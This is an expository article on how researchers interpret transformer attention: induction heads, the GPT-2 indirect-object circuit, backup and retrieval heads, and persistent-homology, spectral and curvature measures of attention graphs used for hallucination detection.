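The critics of attention mostly asked whether a set of weights explains a whole prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained models, usually ask only what one attention head contributes to one kind of task. They treat the head's attention pattern as a hypothesis about where information moves. To test it, they check whether the head writes the information it appears to move, and whether removing the head or changing its input damages the model's behaviour in the expected way. If both checks support the hypothesis, they count the head as explained, at least for that task.

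### Where a head attends and what it writes

This approach relies on the separation between where a head takes information from and what it writes. If $x_i$ is the vector at token $i$, the head's score for attending from token $i$ to token $j$ (before scaling and softmax) and the head's contribution at token $i$ are

$$s_{ij}=x_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,$$

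where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and the four matrices produce queries, keys, outputs and values. Elhage and colleagues call $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ the query-key circuit and $W_OW_V$ the output-value circuit.

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, $x_i$ is the vector for the token itself, so researchers can multiply out the matrices into two tables over the whole vocabulary. One contains the attention score for every pair of tokens, and the other shows how attending to each token changes the probability of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

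The separation predicts certain mistakes. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends from "in" and from "at" back to "keep", and raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". But its output depends only on "keep", so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in their one-layer models.

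In deeper models, the output of one head can enter the queries, keys or values of a later head. It can change where the later head attends if it enters the queries or keys, but if it enters only the values, it changes the information that head moves without changing its attention pattern.

### Induction heads

The two circuits also show how an induction head works with the earlier head it relies on. On a sequence A B … A, the steps are as follows.

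1. At B, the earlier head attends one position back and adds to B's vector the information that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query that matches any key with the information "A came before".
3. B's key contains this information, so the induction head attends from the second A to B.
4. The induction head's output-value circuit copies B, which makes B more likely as the next token.

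The rule is the same whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this test to define an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's probability. They argued that such heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

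In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability it would without the advantage. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models never formed them and never learned much from context.

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause. For example, Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might be learning to combine layers in general at this point. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes the earlier head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models did learn from context, and deeper models did so sooner.

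They also removed heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence is weaker for small models with MLPs, where in-context learning could also come from interactions between the MLPs and attention. They didn't remove heads from their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a removal test on somewhat larger models that had to learn synthetic token sequences from context. When the output of all induction heads was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect, so the number of heads removed doesn't explain the damage.

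The account also explains why the models of Olsson and colleagues became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter* once induction heads had formed. "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so the models predicted it again.

### The circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to a whole group of heads. They gave GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model rated the correct name ("Mary" in this example) above the other 99.3% of the time. They measured this preference as the correct name's output score minus the other's, which averaged 3.56.

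They traced the preference backwards from the output with a method they named path patching. The method runs the model on the original sentence but replaces one head's output with what that head outputs on a sentence with three unrelated names, and only along a chosen route to later parts of the model. If the preference for "Mary" drops, that route matters. The heads they found fall into seven groups.

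| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | Record that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | last word | second "John" | Change the name movers' queries so that they avoid "John" |
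| Name movers | last word | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | last word | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | last word | varies | Take over if the name movers are gone |

The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name, and the more they attended to a name, the more their output favoured it. This pattern suggested that the heads copy names. Wang and colleagues confirmed it by simulating what the heads' output-value circuits would write if the heads put all their attention on a name. That name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

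The negative name movers attend to "Mary" in the same way, but their output makes "Mary" less likely. A heatmap can't show this difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge its predictions.

A familiar attention pattern can suggest the wrong function for a head. The induction heads attend to "went", as their definition predicts, but here they and the duplicate-token heads pass on the position of the first "John" rather than predicting "went" again. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with one that encoded a different position, the preference for "Mary" fell nearly as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect.

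### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues then removed all the name movers at once, expecting the model to fail. The preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Of the eight backup heads they selected, only four had behaved much like name movers before the removal, and one had mostly attended to the wrong name and copied it. Wang and colleagues guess that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had prepared the model to work with parts missing.

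This complicates the removal test. Path patching had shown that the name movers strongly affect the output, but someone who only removed them would have concluded that they hardly matter. Redundant heads cause the same problem for removal as redundant sentences do for leave-one-out. Kadem and Zheng point out that a head's importance depends on which other heads are still there. If removing a head has little effect, that is weak evidence that the head does nothing. A large and specific effect is better evidence that it does something.

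A large effect can also mislead, because setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the failure may be a reaction to that state. Wang and colleagues found that this method gave noisy results, so they instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

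With every head outside the circuit averaged out in this way, the remaining 26 heads kept 87% of the original preference. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, so good performance doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. As a stricter test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still behave alike, whichever heads are removed. Removing randomly chosen heads produced small differences, but a deliberate search found sets of heads that produced differences as large as 3.09, compared with an original preference of 3.56. The model must therefore have other ways to do the task that aren't in the circuit.

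Even so, the account correctly predicted a weakness. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%.

### Retrieval heads

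Copying also matters in very long texts. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the model has to reproduce a short passage (the needle) that contains the answer to a question and is hidden within a long, irrelevant text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) attributes this ability to particular attention heads, called retrieval heads.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains how to find retrieval heads. Each time the model writes a token, a head scores a hit if its largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. The retrieval score measures how much of the needle the head picks out this way. This test is stricter than inspecting a heatmap, since attention has to match the output token by token. But a head could attend to the right token without causing the model to write it, so the score alone doesn't show that the head plays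 a causal role.

The 2024 paper also found that models fine-tuned for chat or for longer texts use the same retrieval heads as the model they came from, so these heads aren't an accident of one training run. Some methods that save memory by discarding part of the stored context make models less factual, which the paper attributes to disabling the retrieval heads. This partly serves as a removal test, but such methods discard other things as well, so the random-head control for induction heads is cleaner evidence.

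### Why a head attends where it does

Knowing that a model wrote "Sally" because a head attended to "Sally" leaves open why the head attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method to answer this and applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first describe the vector at each token as a sum of features, directions that stand for recognisable concepts such as "name of an aunt or uncle". They find the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a small number of parts. The attention score then splits into a sum over pairs of features,

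$$s_{ij}=\sum_{f,g}a_f\,b_g\;v_f^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,v_g+\text{bias and error terms},$$

where $a_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ at the attending token, $b_g$ is the strength of feature $g$ at the attended token, and $v_f$ and $v_g$ are their directions. The largest terms show which combination of concepts attracted the head.

Kamath and colleagues gave a model a prompt about someone who loved visiting Aunt Sally, ending with a second "Aunt" for the model to continue from. The important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers weakened the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only as an input to these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

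They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one compensates, much like the backup heads in GPT-2. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

Two other cases bear more directly on reasoning. When a model had to say whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and another set that does so if they clash. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The attention of these heads therefore depends on whether a statement is correct, and the intervention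 shows that the model uses this attention to answer.

In the other case, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The relevant heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice. But Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because much of that step fell into the error terms. The attention pattern shows the model retrieving an answer it had already identified elsewhere.

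The method also explains attention scores rather than the weights softmax computes from them. Each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores, so a token can get a large weight because the others have low scores. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such effects by hand.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) searches for simple signals that make a head attend, which the model writes into some tokens and reads from others. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) takes a different approach and approximates heads with readable rules, for example that one feature followed later by another makes some output feature more or less likely.

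### Tasks that don't need learned attention

Intervening on a trained model shows what that model uses, but researchers can also test what a task requires by training a model with part of its attention disabled. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of small models. In one, the query and key matrices kept their random starting values. In another, the whole attention pattern was random and stayed the same for every text.

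| Task | Standard model | Random query and key matrices | Fixed random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value in a list of pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Judging Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 69% | 67% |

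Random query and key matrices do little harm. The attention pattern still depends on the text, because the matrices act on vectors that the rest of the model can adapt. Dong and colleagues found that an induction head still formed in such a model. On educational web text, the model's log perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.16, compared with 3.05 for the standard model and 4.08 for one with fixed patterns. An induction head therefore doesn't need learned query and key matrices, and anyone who studies the matrices without the vectors that enter them could miss how the head works.

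A fixed attention pattern contains no information about the model's input. It is useless for retrieval but good enough for addition, parentheses and sentiment. Much of the 2019 dispute was about sentiment classification, so it is less surprising that very different attention weights often gave nearly the same prediction. The addition results also show that a model can calculate correctly without any trace of the calculation in its attention patterns.

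MLPs matter most for memorising. When Dong and colleagues froze them instead, accuracy on the random pairs fell to 19%.

These experiments are limited as evidence about standard models, because a standard model may rely on attention for a task that another model could perform without it. Only an intervention on a given model can determine whether that model relies on attention for the task.

### Training models to attend less

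A further approach is to change the model so that its patterns become easier to read. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed:

$$\text{output}=\left[G\odot\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)\right]V,\qquad P(G_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j).$$

Here $G$ is the table of gates, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma$ turns the match between query and key into a probability. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error below a set limit. Since a closed gate removes a link completely, a head can do nothing at a token without sending its attention to a sink.

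GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its links, and its prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. For copying a string of letters, that set had 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. The 9 heads also had much cleaner induction patterns. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

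These explanations apply to the sparse models, and a nearly identical loss doesn't show that the original model worked the same way. The result can even count against interpreting the original's attention patterns. Jain and Wallace found that small classifiers could make almost the same predictions with very different attention weights, and the same happens here in whole language models. Draye and colleagues themselves warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, says the method's main limitation is that it requires fine-tuning an already trained model.

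### How much of a model these accounts cover

The name circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Each matters only at certain words, so the circuit makes up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. The circuit covers one type of sentence, which Wang and colleagues built from 15 templates. Other tasks can involve many more heads, such as copying letters, which involves 61 in the same model.

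MLPs further limit how much of the computation attention patterns can explain. Wang and colleagues didn't analyse the MLPs, yet removing all of them after the first layer left the model unable to choose the right name. Elhage and colleagues estimate that accounts based on attention alone can cover well under a third of a standard transformer's parameters, because many heads also interact with the MLPs.

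Explaining what a head does on one task also doesn't explain what it does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text and found that their behaviour rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested. One head known for measuring the width of a line of text also links the two parts of split words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year. Unexpectedly, it attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

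The head that selects multiple-choice answers seems to serve a more general function of finding earlier content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues think this is probably its only function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test the idea on every example.

Luger and colleagues could only partly explain another head. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. Its behaviour in ordinary text was much harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a", and the later head attended to "a" because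 of that information. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

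## How the shape of attention is measured

Explaining heads one at a time is slow, and the existing explanations cover small parts of a model. Other researchers don't try to explain what each head does. They treat the whole attention pattern as a network, called the attention graph, and summarize it with a few numbers. These numbers measure very different things, even when people call them all measures of connectivity.

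Suppose a head in a model with a causal mask produces this pattern for four tokens:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.6&0.4&0&0\\0.2&0.7&0.1&0\\0.1&0.1&0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Token 3, for example, gives 0.2 of its attention to token 1, 0.7 to token 2 and 0.1 to itself. Most measures need links without a direction, and some need distances that are short between strongly linked tokens. A common method averages the pattern with its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) and subtracts the result from 1. One measure below uses 1 minus the raw weight instead.

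| Pair of tokens | Raw weight | Averaged weight | 1 − averaged weight | 1 − raw weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |

### Clusters and barcodes

The obvious way to study such a graph is to keep the links at or above a threshold weight and count what is left. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) warn in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* that the result depends heavily on the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.30 on the averaged weights keeps all four tokens connected. At 0.31, only the link between tokens 2 and 3 is left, so the graph has three clusters.

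Persistent homology records when clusters and loops appear and vanish across all thresholds. Researchers introduced it to the study of attention by applying it to BERT's attention patterns to distinguish machine-written texts from human ones.

AlMarri uses a simple version, zero-dimensional persistent homology, which tracks only clusters. The distance between two tokens is 1 minus their averaged attention weight. At threshold 0, every token is its own cluster. Tokens 2 and 3 merge at 0.65, and tokens 1 and 4 join them at 0.70. The remaining links, at 0.90 and 0.95, change nothing because they connect tokens already in the same cluster.

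A barcode records this history with one horizontal bar per cluster. Each bar runs from the threshold where the cluster appears to the threshold where it merges into another. The example has four bars, all starting at 0. One ends at 0.65 and two end at 0.70. The fourth never ends because one cluster always remains, and researchers usually leave this bar out.

The three merge values, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.70, are also the link lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the tokens with the smallest total length. Merge values match the tree's link lengths in any such graph. Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way to find the tree, goes through the links from shortest to longest and keeps each one that joins two separate clusters. Bars end at exactly those links. The cluster barcode therefore contains only the lengths of the tree's links, and one can compute it without any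 topology.

AlMarri summarises each head's merge values in ten numbers: their mean, standard deviation, five quantiles, maximum, sum and entropy. In the example, the mean is 0.683 and the sum is 2.05. BERT has 144 heads, so each sentence becomes a list of 1,440 numbers.

### Loops

One-dimensional persistent homology tracks loops. Kushnareva and colleagues illustrate them with a BERT head that reads "I love you", which makes five tokens with the markers at the start and end. Keeping only the stronger links leaves six of them, and they connect all five tokens. The number of independent loops in a graph is

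$$\text{loops}=\text{links}-\text{tokens}+\text{clusters},$$

so this graph has 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. At a stricter threshold, the graph breaks into two clusters and both loops are gone.

Other constructions count loops differently. The Vietoris-Rips complex, which is standard in persistent homology, fills in the triangle between any three tokens once all three are linked, so the triangle doesn't count as a loop. Suppose four tokens form a square with sides of length 0.5 and diagonals of length 0.8. A loop appears at 0.5, when the sides close, and vanishes at 0.8, when the diagonals divide the square into filled triangles, so its bar runs from 0.5 to 0.8. If only links are counted, the diagonals instead raise the number of loops from one to three.

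The four-token example has no loop bars in the Vietoris-Rips complex, because every loop that closes is a triangle, which the complex fills immediately. The simple count gives three loops by the end.

### How far the response is from the prompt

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) adapted the cluster barcode to detect hallucinations, answers that are false or that the given source doesn't support. Their score, MTop-Div, is meant to measure how loosely the response is attached to the prompt. They use 1 minus the raw weight as the distance between tokens, and set all distances between prompt tokens to zero because they expect links within the prompt to add mostly noise. MTop-Div is then the total length of the bars.

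If tokens 1 and 2 are the prompt and tokens 3 and 4 are the response, the prompt tokens form a single cluster from the start. Token 3 joins it at 0.3 through its link to token 2, and token 4 joins at 0.4 through its link to token 3. MTop-Div is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. To compare responses of different lengths, Bazarova and colleagues divide MTop-Div by the number of response tokens, which gives 0.35 here.

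The result is again the length of a set of links. With the prompt distances at zero, the minimum spanning tree first connects the prompt tokens at no cost, then attaches each response token as cheaply as possible. Removing the free links leaves a spanning forest, one or more trees that each grow from a prompt token. It has exactly one link for each response token, so

$$\text{MTop-Div}(R,P)=\sum_{(i,j)\in F}(1-A_{ij}),\qquad 0\le\text{MTop-Div}(R,P)\le|R|,$$

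where $P$ is the prompt, $R$ the response, $F$ the forest and $|R|$ the number of response tokens. MTop-Div is also stable. If no attention weight changes by more than $\varepsilon$, it changes by at most $\varepsilon|R|$, whereas a count at one fixed threshold can jump.

Bazarova and colleagues interpret MTop-Div as the novelty of the response, but this is only an analogy. They show that MTop-Div is at least as large as the increase in the length of the minimum spanning tree when the response tokens join the prompt tokens. Statisticians use the length of such trees to estimate how spread out a set of points is, but that estimate applies to points in an ordinary space, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Attention distances can break this rule. In the example, the direct distance from token 1 to token 3 is 0.8, but the route through token 2 has a length of only 0.4 + 0.3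 = 0.7. The spanning-forest identity holds even when the distances break this rule.

A low MTop-Div doesn't require much direct attention to the prompt either. Token 4 gives the prompt tokens only 0.2 of its attention, but it adds little to the total because it connects through token 3. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) object in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* that the measure may not account for strong links to irrelevant prompt tokens. In the extreme case of an attention sink, where every response token gives all its attention to an opening marker in the prompt, MTop-Div is 0, the same as for a response that attends only to the right evidence.

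### Following loops from layer to layer

Ordinary persistent homology needs a graph that only grows, as it does when the distance threshold rises and adds links. From one layer of a model to the next, links vanish as well as appear. Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, use zigzag persistence, which allows both. They average the heads in each layer, keep the strongest 10% of the links, and place between the graphs $G_l$ and $G_{l+1}$ of neighbouring layers a graph with the links of both:

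$$G_l\;\subseteq\;G_l\cup G_{l+1}\;\supseteq\;G_{l+1}.$$

A loop survives the step from one layer to the next if both layers contain all its links. For example, suppose tokens a, b and c form a triangle in layer 1, which counts as a loop because Samaga and colleagues don't fill triangles. In layer 2, the triangle remains and a link between c and d appears. In layer 3, the link between a and c disappears and one between a and d appears, which leaves a square. The triangle's bar covers layers 1 and 2 and ends in the step to layer 3, where a new bar begins for the square. The bars now measure how many layers a loop lasts rather than a range of thresholds.

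They discard bars shorter than five layers as noise and turn the rest into input for a classifier. They tried a heat map of where bars begin and end, a curve that counts the bars present at each stage, and the entropy of the bar lengths.

Samaga and colleagues suggest that long-lasting loops may reflect a stable concept, and that many short-lived ones may reflect circular reasoning. The second idea doesn't fit models with a causal mask, because information in them can't travel in a circle. In a triangle, for example, token 3 attends to token 1 both directly and through token 2. These links form a loop only if one ignores their direction.

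The number of loops in a layer also depends heavily on the length of the text. Keeping 10% of all token pairs as links gives a 100-token text 495 links and therefore at least 495 − 100 + 1 = 396 loops, whatever the model attends to. A 50-token text has at least 73. How long the loops last can still depend on the model's attention.

### The Laplacian and the Fiedler value

Noël measures connectivity with eigenvalues instead. The starting point is the averaged weights, which Noël also averages over all heads in a layer. Let $W$ be the resulting table and $D$ a diagonal matrix with each token's degree, the total weight of its links. The graph Laplacian is $L=D-W$. For the example, treated as a layer with a single head, it is

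$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0.45&-0.30&-0.10&-0.05\\-0.30&0.70&-0.35&-0.05\\-0.10&-0.35&0.75&-0.30\\-0.05&-0.05&-0.30&0.40\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attention that tokens give to themselves cancels out. To see what the matrix does, assign a number $x_i$ to every token. Then

$$x^{\top}Lx=\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2,$$

which is small if strongly linked tokens have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of $L$ are patterns of numbers over the tokens, ordered by their eigenvalues from smooth to rough. The smoothest pattern gives every token the same number and has eigenvalue 0. The example's eigenvalues are 0, 0.39, 0.75 and 1.15.

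The second-smallest eigenvalue is the Fiedler value,

$$\lambda_2=\min_{x\perp\mathbf 1,\ \|x\|=1}x^{\top}Lx.$$

The Fiedler value, $\lambda_2$, measures how hard it is to split the graph in two. If the graph is already in separate pieces, each piece can have its own number without any link joining tokens with different numbers, so $\lambda_2$ is 0. In the example, $\lambda_2$ is 0.39, and its eigenvector is negative for tokens 1 and 2 and positive for tokens 3 and 4, so the graph is weakest roughly between those two pairs. The links across that split have a total weight of 0.55, or 0.275 per token on either side. For any split, the weight per token on the smaller side is at least half of $\lambda_2$, so a high Fiedler value rules out a split that cuts only a little weight per token.

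### Measures that also use hidden states

Noël's other measures combine the attention graph with the hidden states, the vectors that the tokens have at that layer. Let $X$ hold these vectors as rows and $U$ the eigenvectors of $L$ as columns. Then $\hat X=U^{\top}X$ splits the hidden states into a smooth part and increasingly rough ones, much as a Fourier transform splits a sound into low and high frequencies. The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the share that belongs to the rougher half:

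$$\text{HFER}=\frac{\sum_{m>K}\|\hat X_m\|^2}{\sum_{m}\|\hat X_m\|^2},$$

where $K$ is normally half the number of tokens. A low ratio means that tokens with strong links between them tend to have similar hidden states.

HFER can change while attention stays the same. Suppose the hidden state of each token in the example is a single number. The ratio is 0.21 if the numbers are 1, 1, −1, −1 and 0.81 if they are 1, −1, 1, −1. Adding 3 to each of the alternating numbers leaves the differences between tokens unchanged but lowers the ratio from 0.81 to 0.08, because a value shared by all tokens counts as perfectly smooth. A difference in HFER between two texts may therefore come from the hidden states rather than the shape of attention.

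The same is true of spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the hidden states spread over the eigenvectors, and of smoothness,

$$1-\frac{\text{Tr}(X^{\top}LX)}{\lambda_N\|X\|^2},$$

where $\lambda_N$ is the largest eigenvalue. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so smoothness must too. But Noël reports average values as high as 1.012 and as low as −0.144, which the published formula can't produce. The code presumably computes something slightly different, and it isn't clear what the smoothness results measure. Of Noël's measures, only the Fiedler value depends on attention alone.

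### Curvature

Jalilifard and colleagues look for bottlenecks, places where information from many tokens has to pass through a narrow route. They use Forman-Ricci curvature, which gives each link a number. Multiplied out, their formula for the link between tokens $u$ and $v$ is

$$F(u,v)=w_u+w_v-w_u\sum_{z\ne v}\sqrt{\frac{w_{uv}}{w_{uz}}}-w_v\sum_{y\ne u}\sqrt{\frac{w_{uv}}{w_{vy}}},$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the link, $w_u$ is the total weight of the links at $u$, and the sums run over the other neighbours of $u$ and $v$. The curvature is very negative if the link is much stronger than the others around it, which Jalilifard and colleagues interpret as a bottleneck. With the averaged weights of the example, the strongest link, between tokens 2 and 3, has a curvature of −3.37. The weak link between tokens 1 and 4 has −0.22.

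They describe the subtracted part as measuring alternative, triangular routes between the two tokens, but its sums include every neighbour, even those that offer no such route. The sums also grow with the number of neighbours. If every token attends equally to every token, each link has a curvature of −1.5 in a text of 4 tokens and about −192 in a text of 100, although neither graph has a bottleneck.

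Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that features based on single links depend on length, and that the exact curvature is slow to compute. Their detector therefore uses two substitutes. The first is the entropy of a head's attention, because evenly spread attention gives both the highest entropy and the smallest penalty. The second is the sum of the two tokens' out-degrees, the attention they give to other tokens. Since the attention weights in a row sum to 1, a token's out-degree is 1 minus the attention it gives itself. For tokens 2 and 3 in the example, the sum is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The detector measures how evenly attention is spread and how much tokens attend to themselves, both of which are much simpler than curvature.

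### Topological, spectral and geometric measures

Strictly speaking, only the numbers of clusters and loops are topological, because they depend on which links exist and not on the links' weights. Barcodes record how these numbers change across thresholds or layers. The lengths of cluster bars, and therefore MTop-Div, also depend on the weights. The Fiedler value and HFER are spectral because they come from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix. Among spectral quantities, only the number of zero eigenvalues is topological, because it equals the number of clusters. Forman-Ricci curvature is geometric.

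The table compares the example with two simple patterns of the same size. In all three, tokens 1 and 2 are the prompt. In the first simple pattern, every token gives all its attention to the first token, as with a perfect attention sink. In the second, every token after the first gives all its attention to the one before it.

| Pattern | Merge values | MTop-Div | Fiedler value | Average curvature |
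|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-token example | 0.65, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.39 | −1.67 |
| All attention on the first token | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| All attention on the previous token | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The cluster barcode and MTop-Div are the same for a sink and a chain, but the Fiedler value is higher for the sink, and the gap grows with the number of tokens. At 100 tokens, it is still 0.50 for the sink but only 0.0005 for the chain. A graph with a high Fiedler value may therefore be one in which most tokens attend to the same meaningless marker. Curvature is instead higher for the chain, even though everything that travels along a chain has to pass through the tokens in the middle.

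### Choices that change the result

Averaging heads can produce a graph unlike that of any individual head. If one head follows the sink pattern above and another the chain, their average has merge values of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75, so its clusters merge later than in either head. Yet its Fiedler value of 0.57 is higher than either head's, which makes it look better connected. Samaga and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide a strong signal from a single head. AlMarri, Kushnareva and colleagues, and Bazarova and colleagues keep the heads separate when they compute their measures.

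Noël compared several ways of combining attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The default, which weights each head by its total attention, gave a best separation between valid and invalid proofs of 3.00 standard deviations. A plain average gave 2.91, and using only one head gave 2.54. Softmax gives every head the same total attention, so the default and the plain average should be identical. The small difference between them is another sign that the code departs from the formulas.

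Thresholds still matter for several of these methods. Kushnareva and colleagues also compare attention graphs with simple templates, such as attention to the previous token. The distance is

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{\text{links in only one of the two graphs}}{\text{links in the first}+\text{links in the second}}}.$$

With self-attention excluded and a threshold of 0.60 on the raw weights, the four-token example matches the previous-token template exactly, so $d=0$. Raising the threshold to 0.65 leaves only one of the three links, and $d$ rises to 0.71.

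Samaga and colleagues compared thresholds by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The entropy of the bar lengths gave an AUROC of 0.754 when they kept 30% of the links, 0.670 at 10% and 0.748 at 5%. This drop and recovery suggests noise at least as much as a real effect of the threshold. The heat map's AUROC varied less, from 0.715 to 0.735.

Researchers also differ in how they remove the direction of links. Kushnareva and colleagues' undirected graphs link two tokens if the weight in either direction reaches the threshold, whereas AlMarri and Noël average the two weights. In BERT, where tokens attend in both directions, this choice can change which links count as strong. A pair with weights of 0.6 and 0 averages 0.3, so averaging ranks it below a pair with 0.4 in both directions, but with a threshold of 0.5 only the first pair is linked.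 In a single head with a causal mask, one of the two weights is always 0, so averaging halves every weight without changing their order. The spanning tree keeps the same links, but their lengths change, and MTop-Div in the example would be 1.35 instead of 0.7.

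## The view that the shape of attention tracks reasoning

Several research groups think the attention graph as a whole can show whether a model is reasoning well. In their view, sound reasoning moves information coherently from the relevant parts of a text to the tokens that depend on it, and this produces a recognisable graph. Samaga and colleagues hypothesise that tokens in a faithful answer attend to the relevant evidence consistently across layers, and that hallucinations may arise when this pattern breaks down. Noël expects valid proofs to produce smooth, well-connected graphs, and suggests a general law that valid output requires a connected attention graph.

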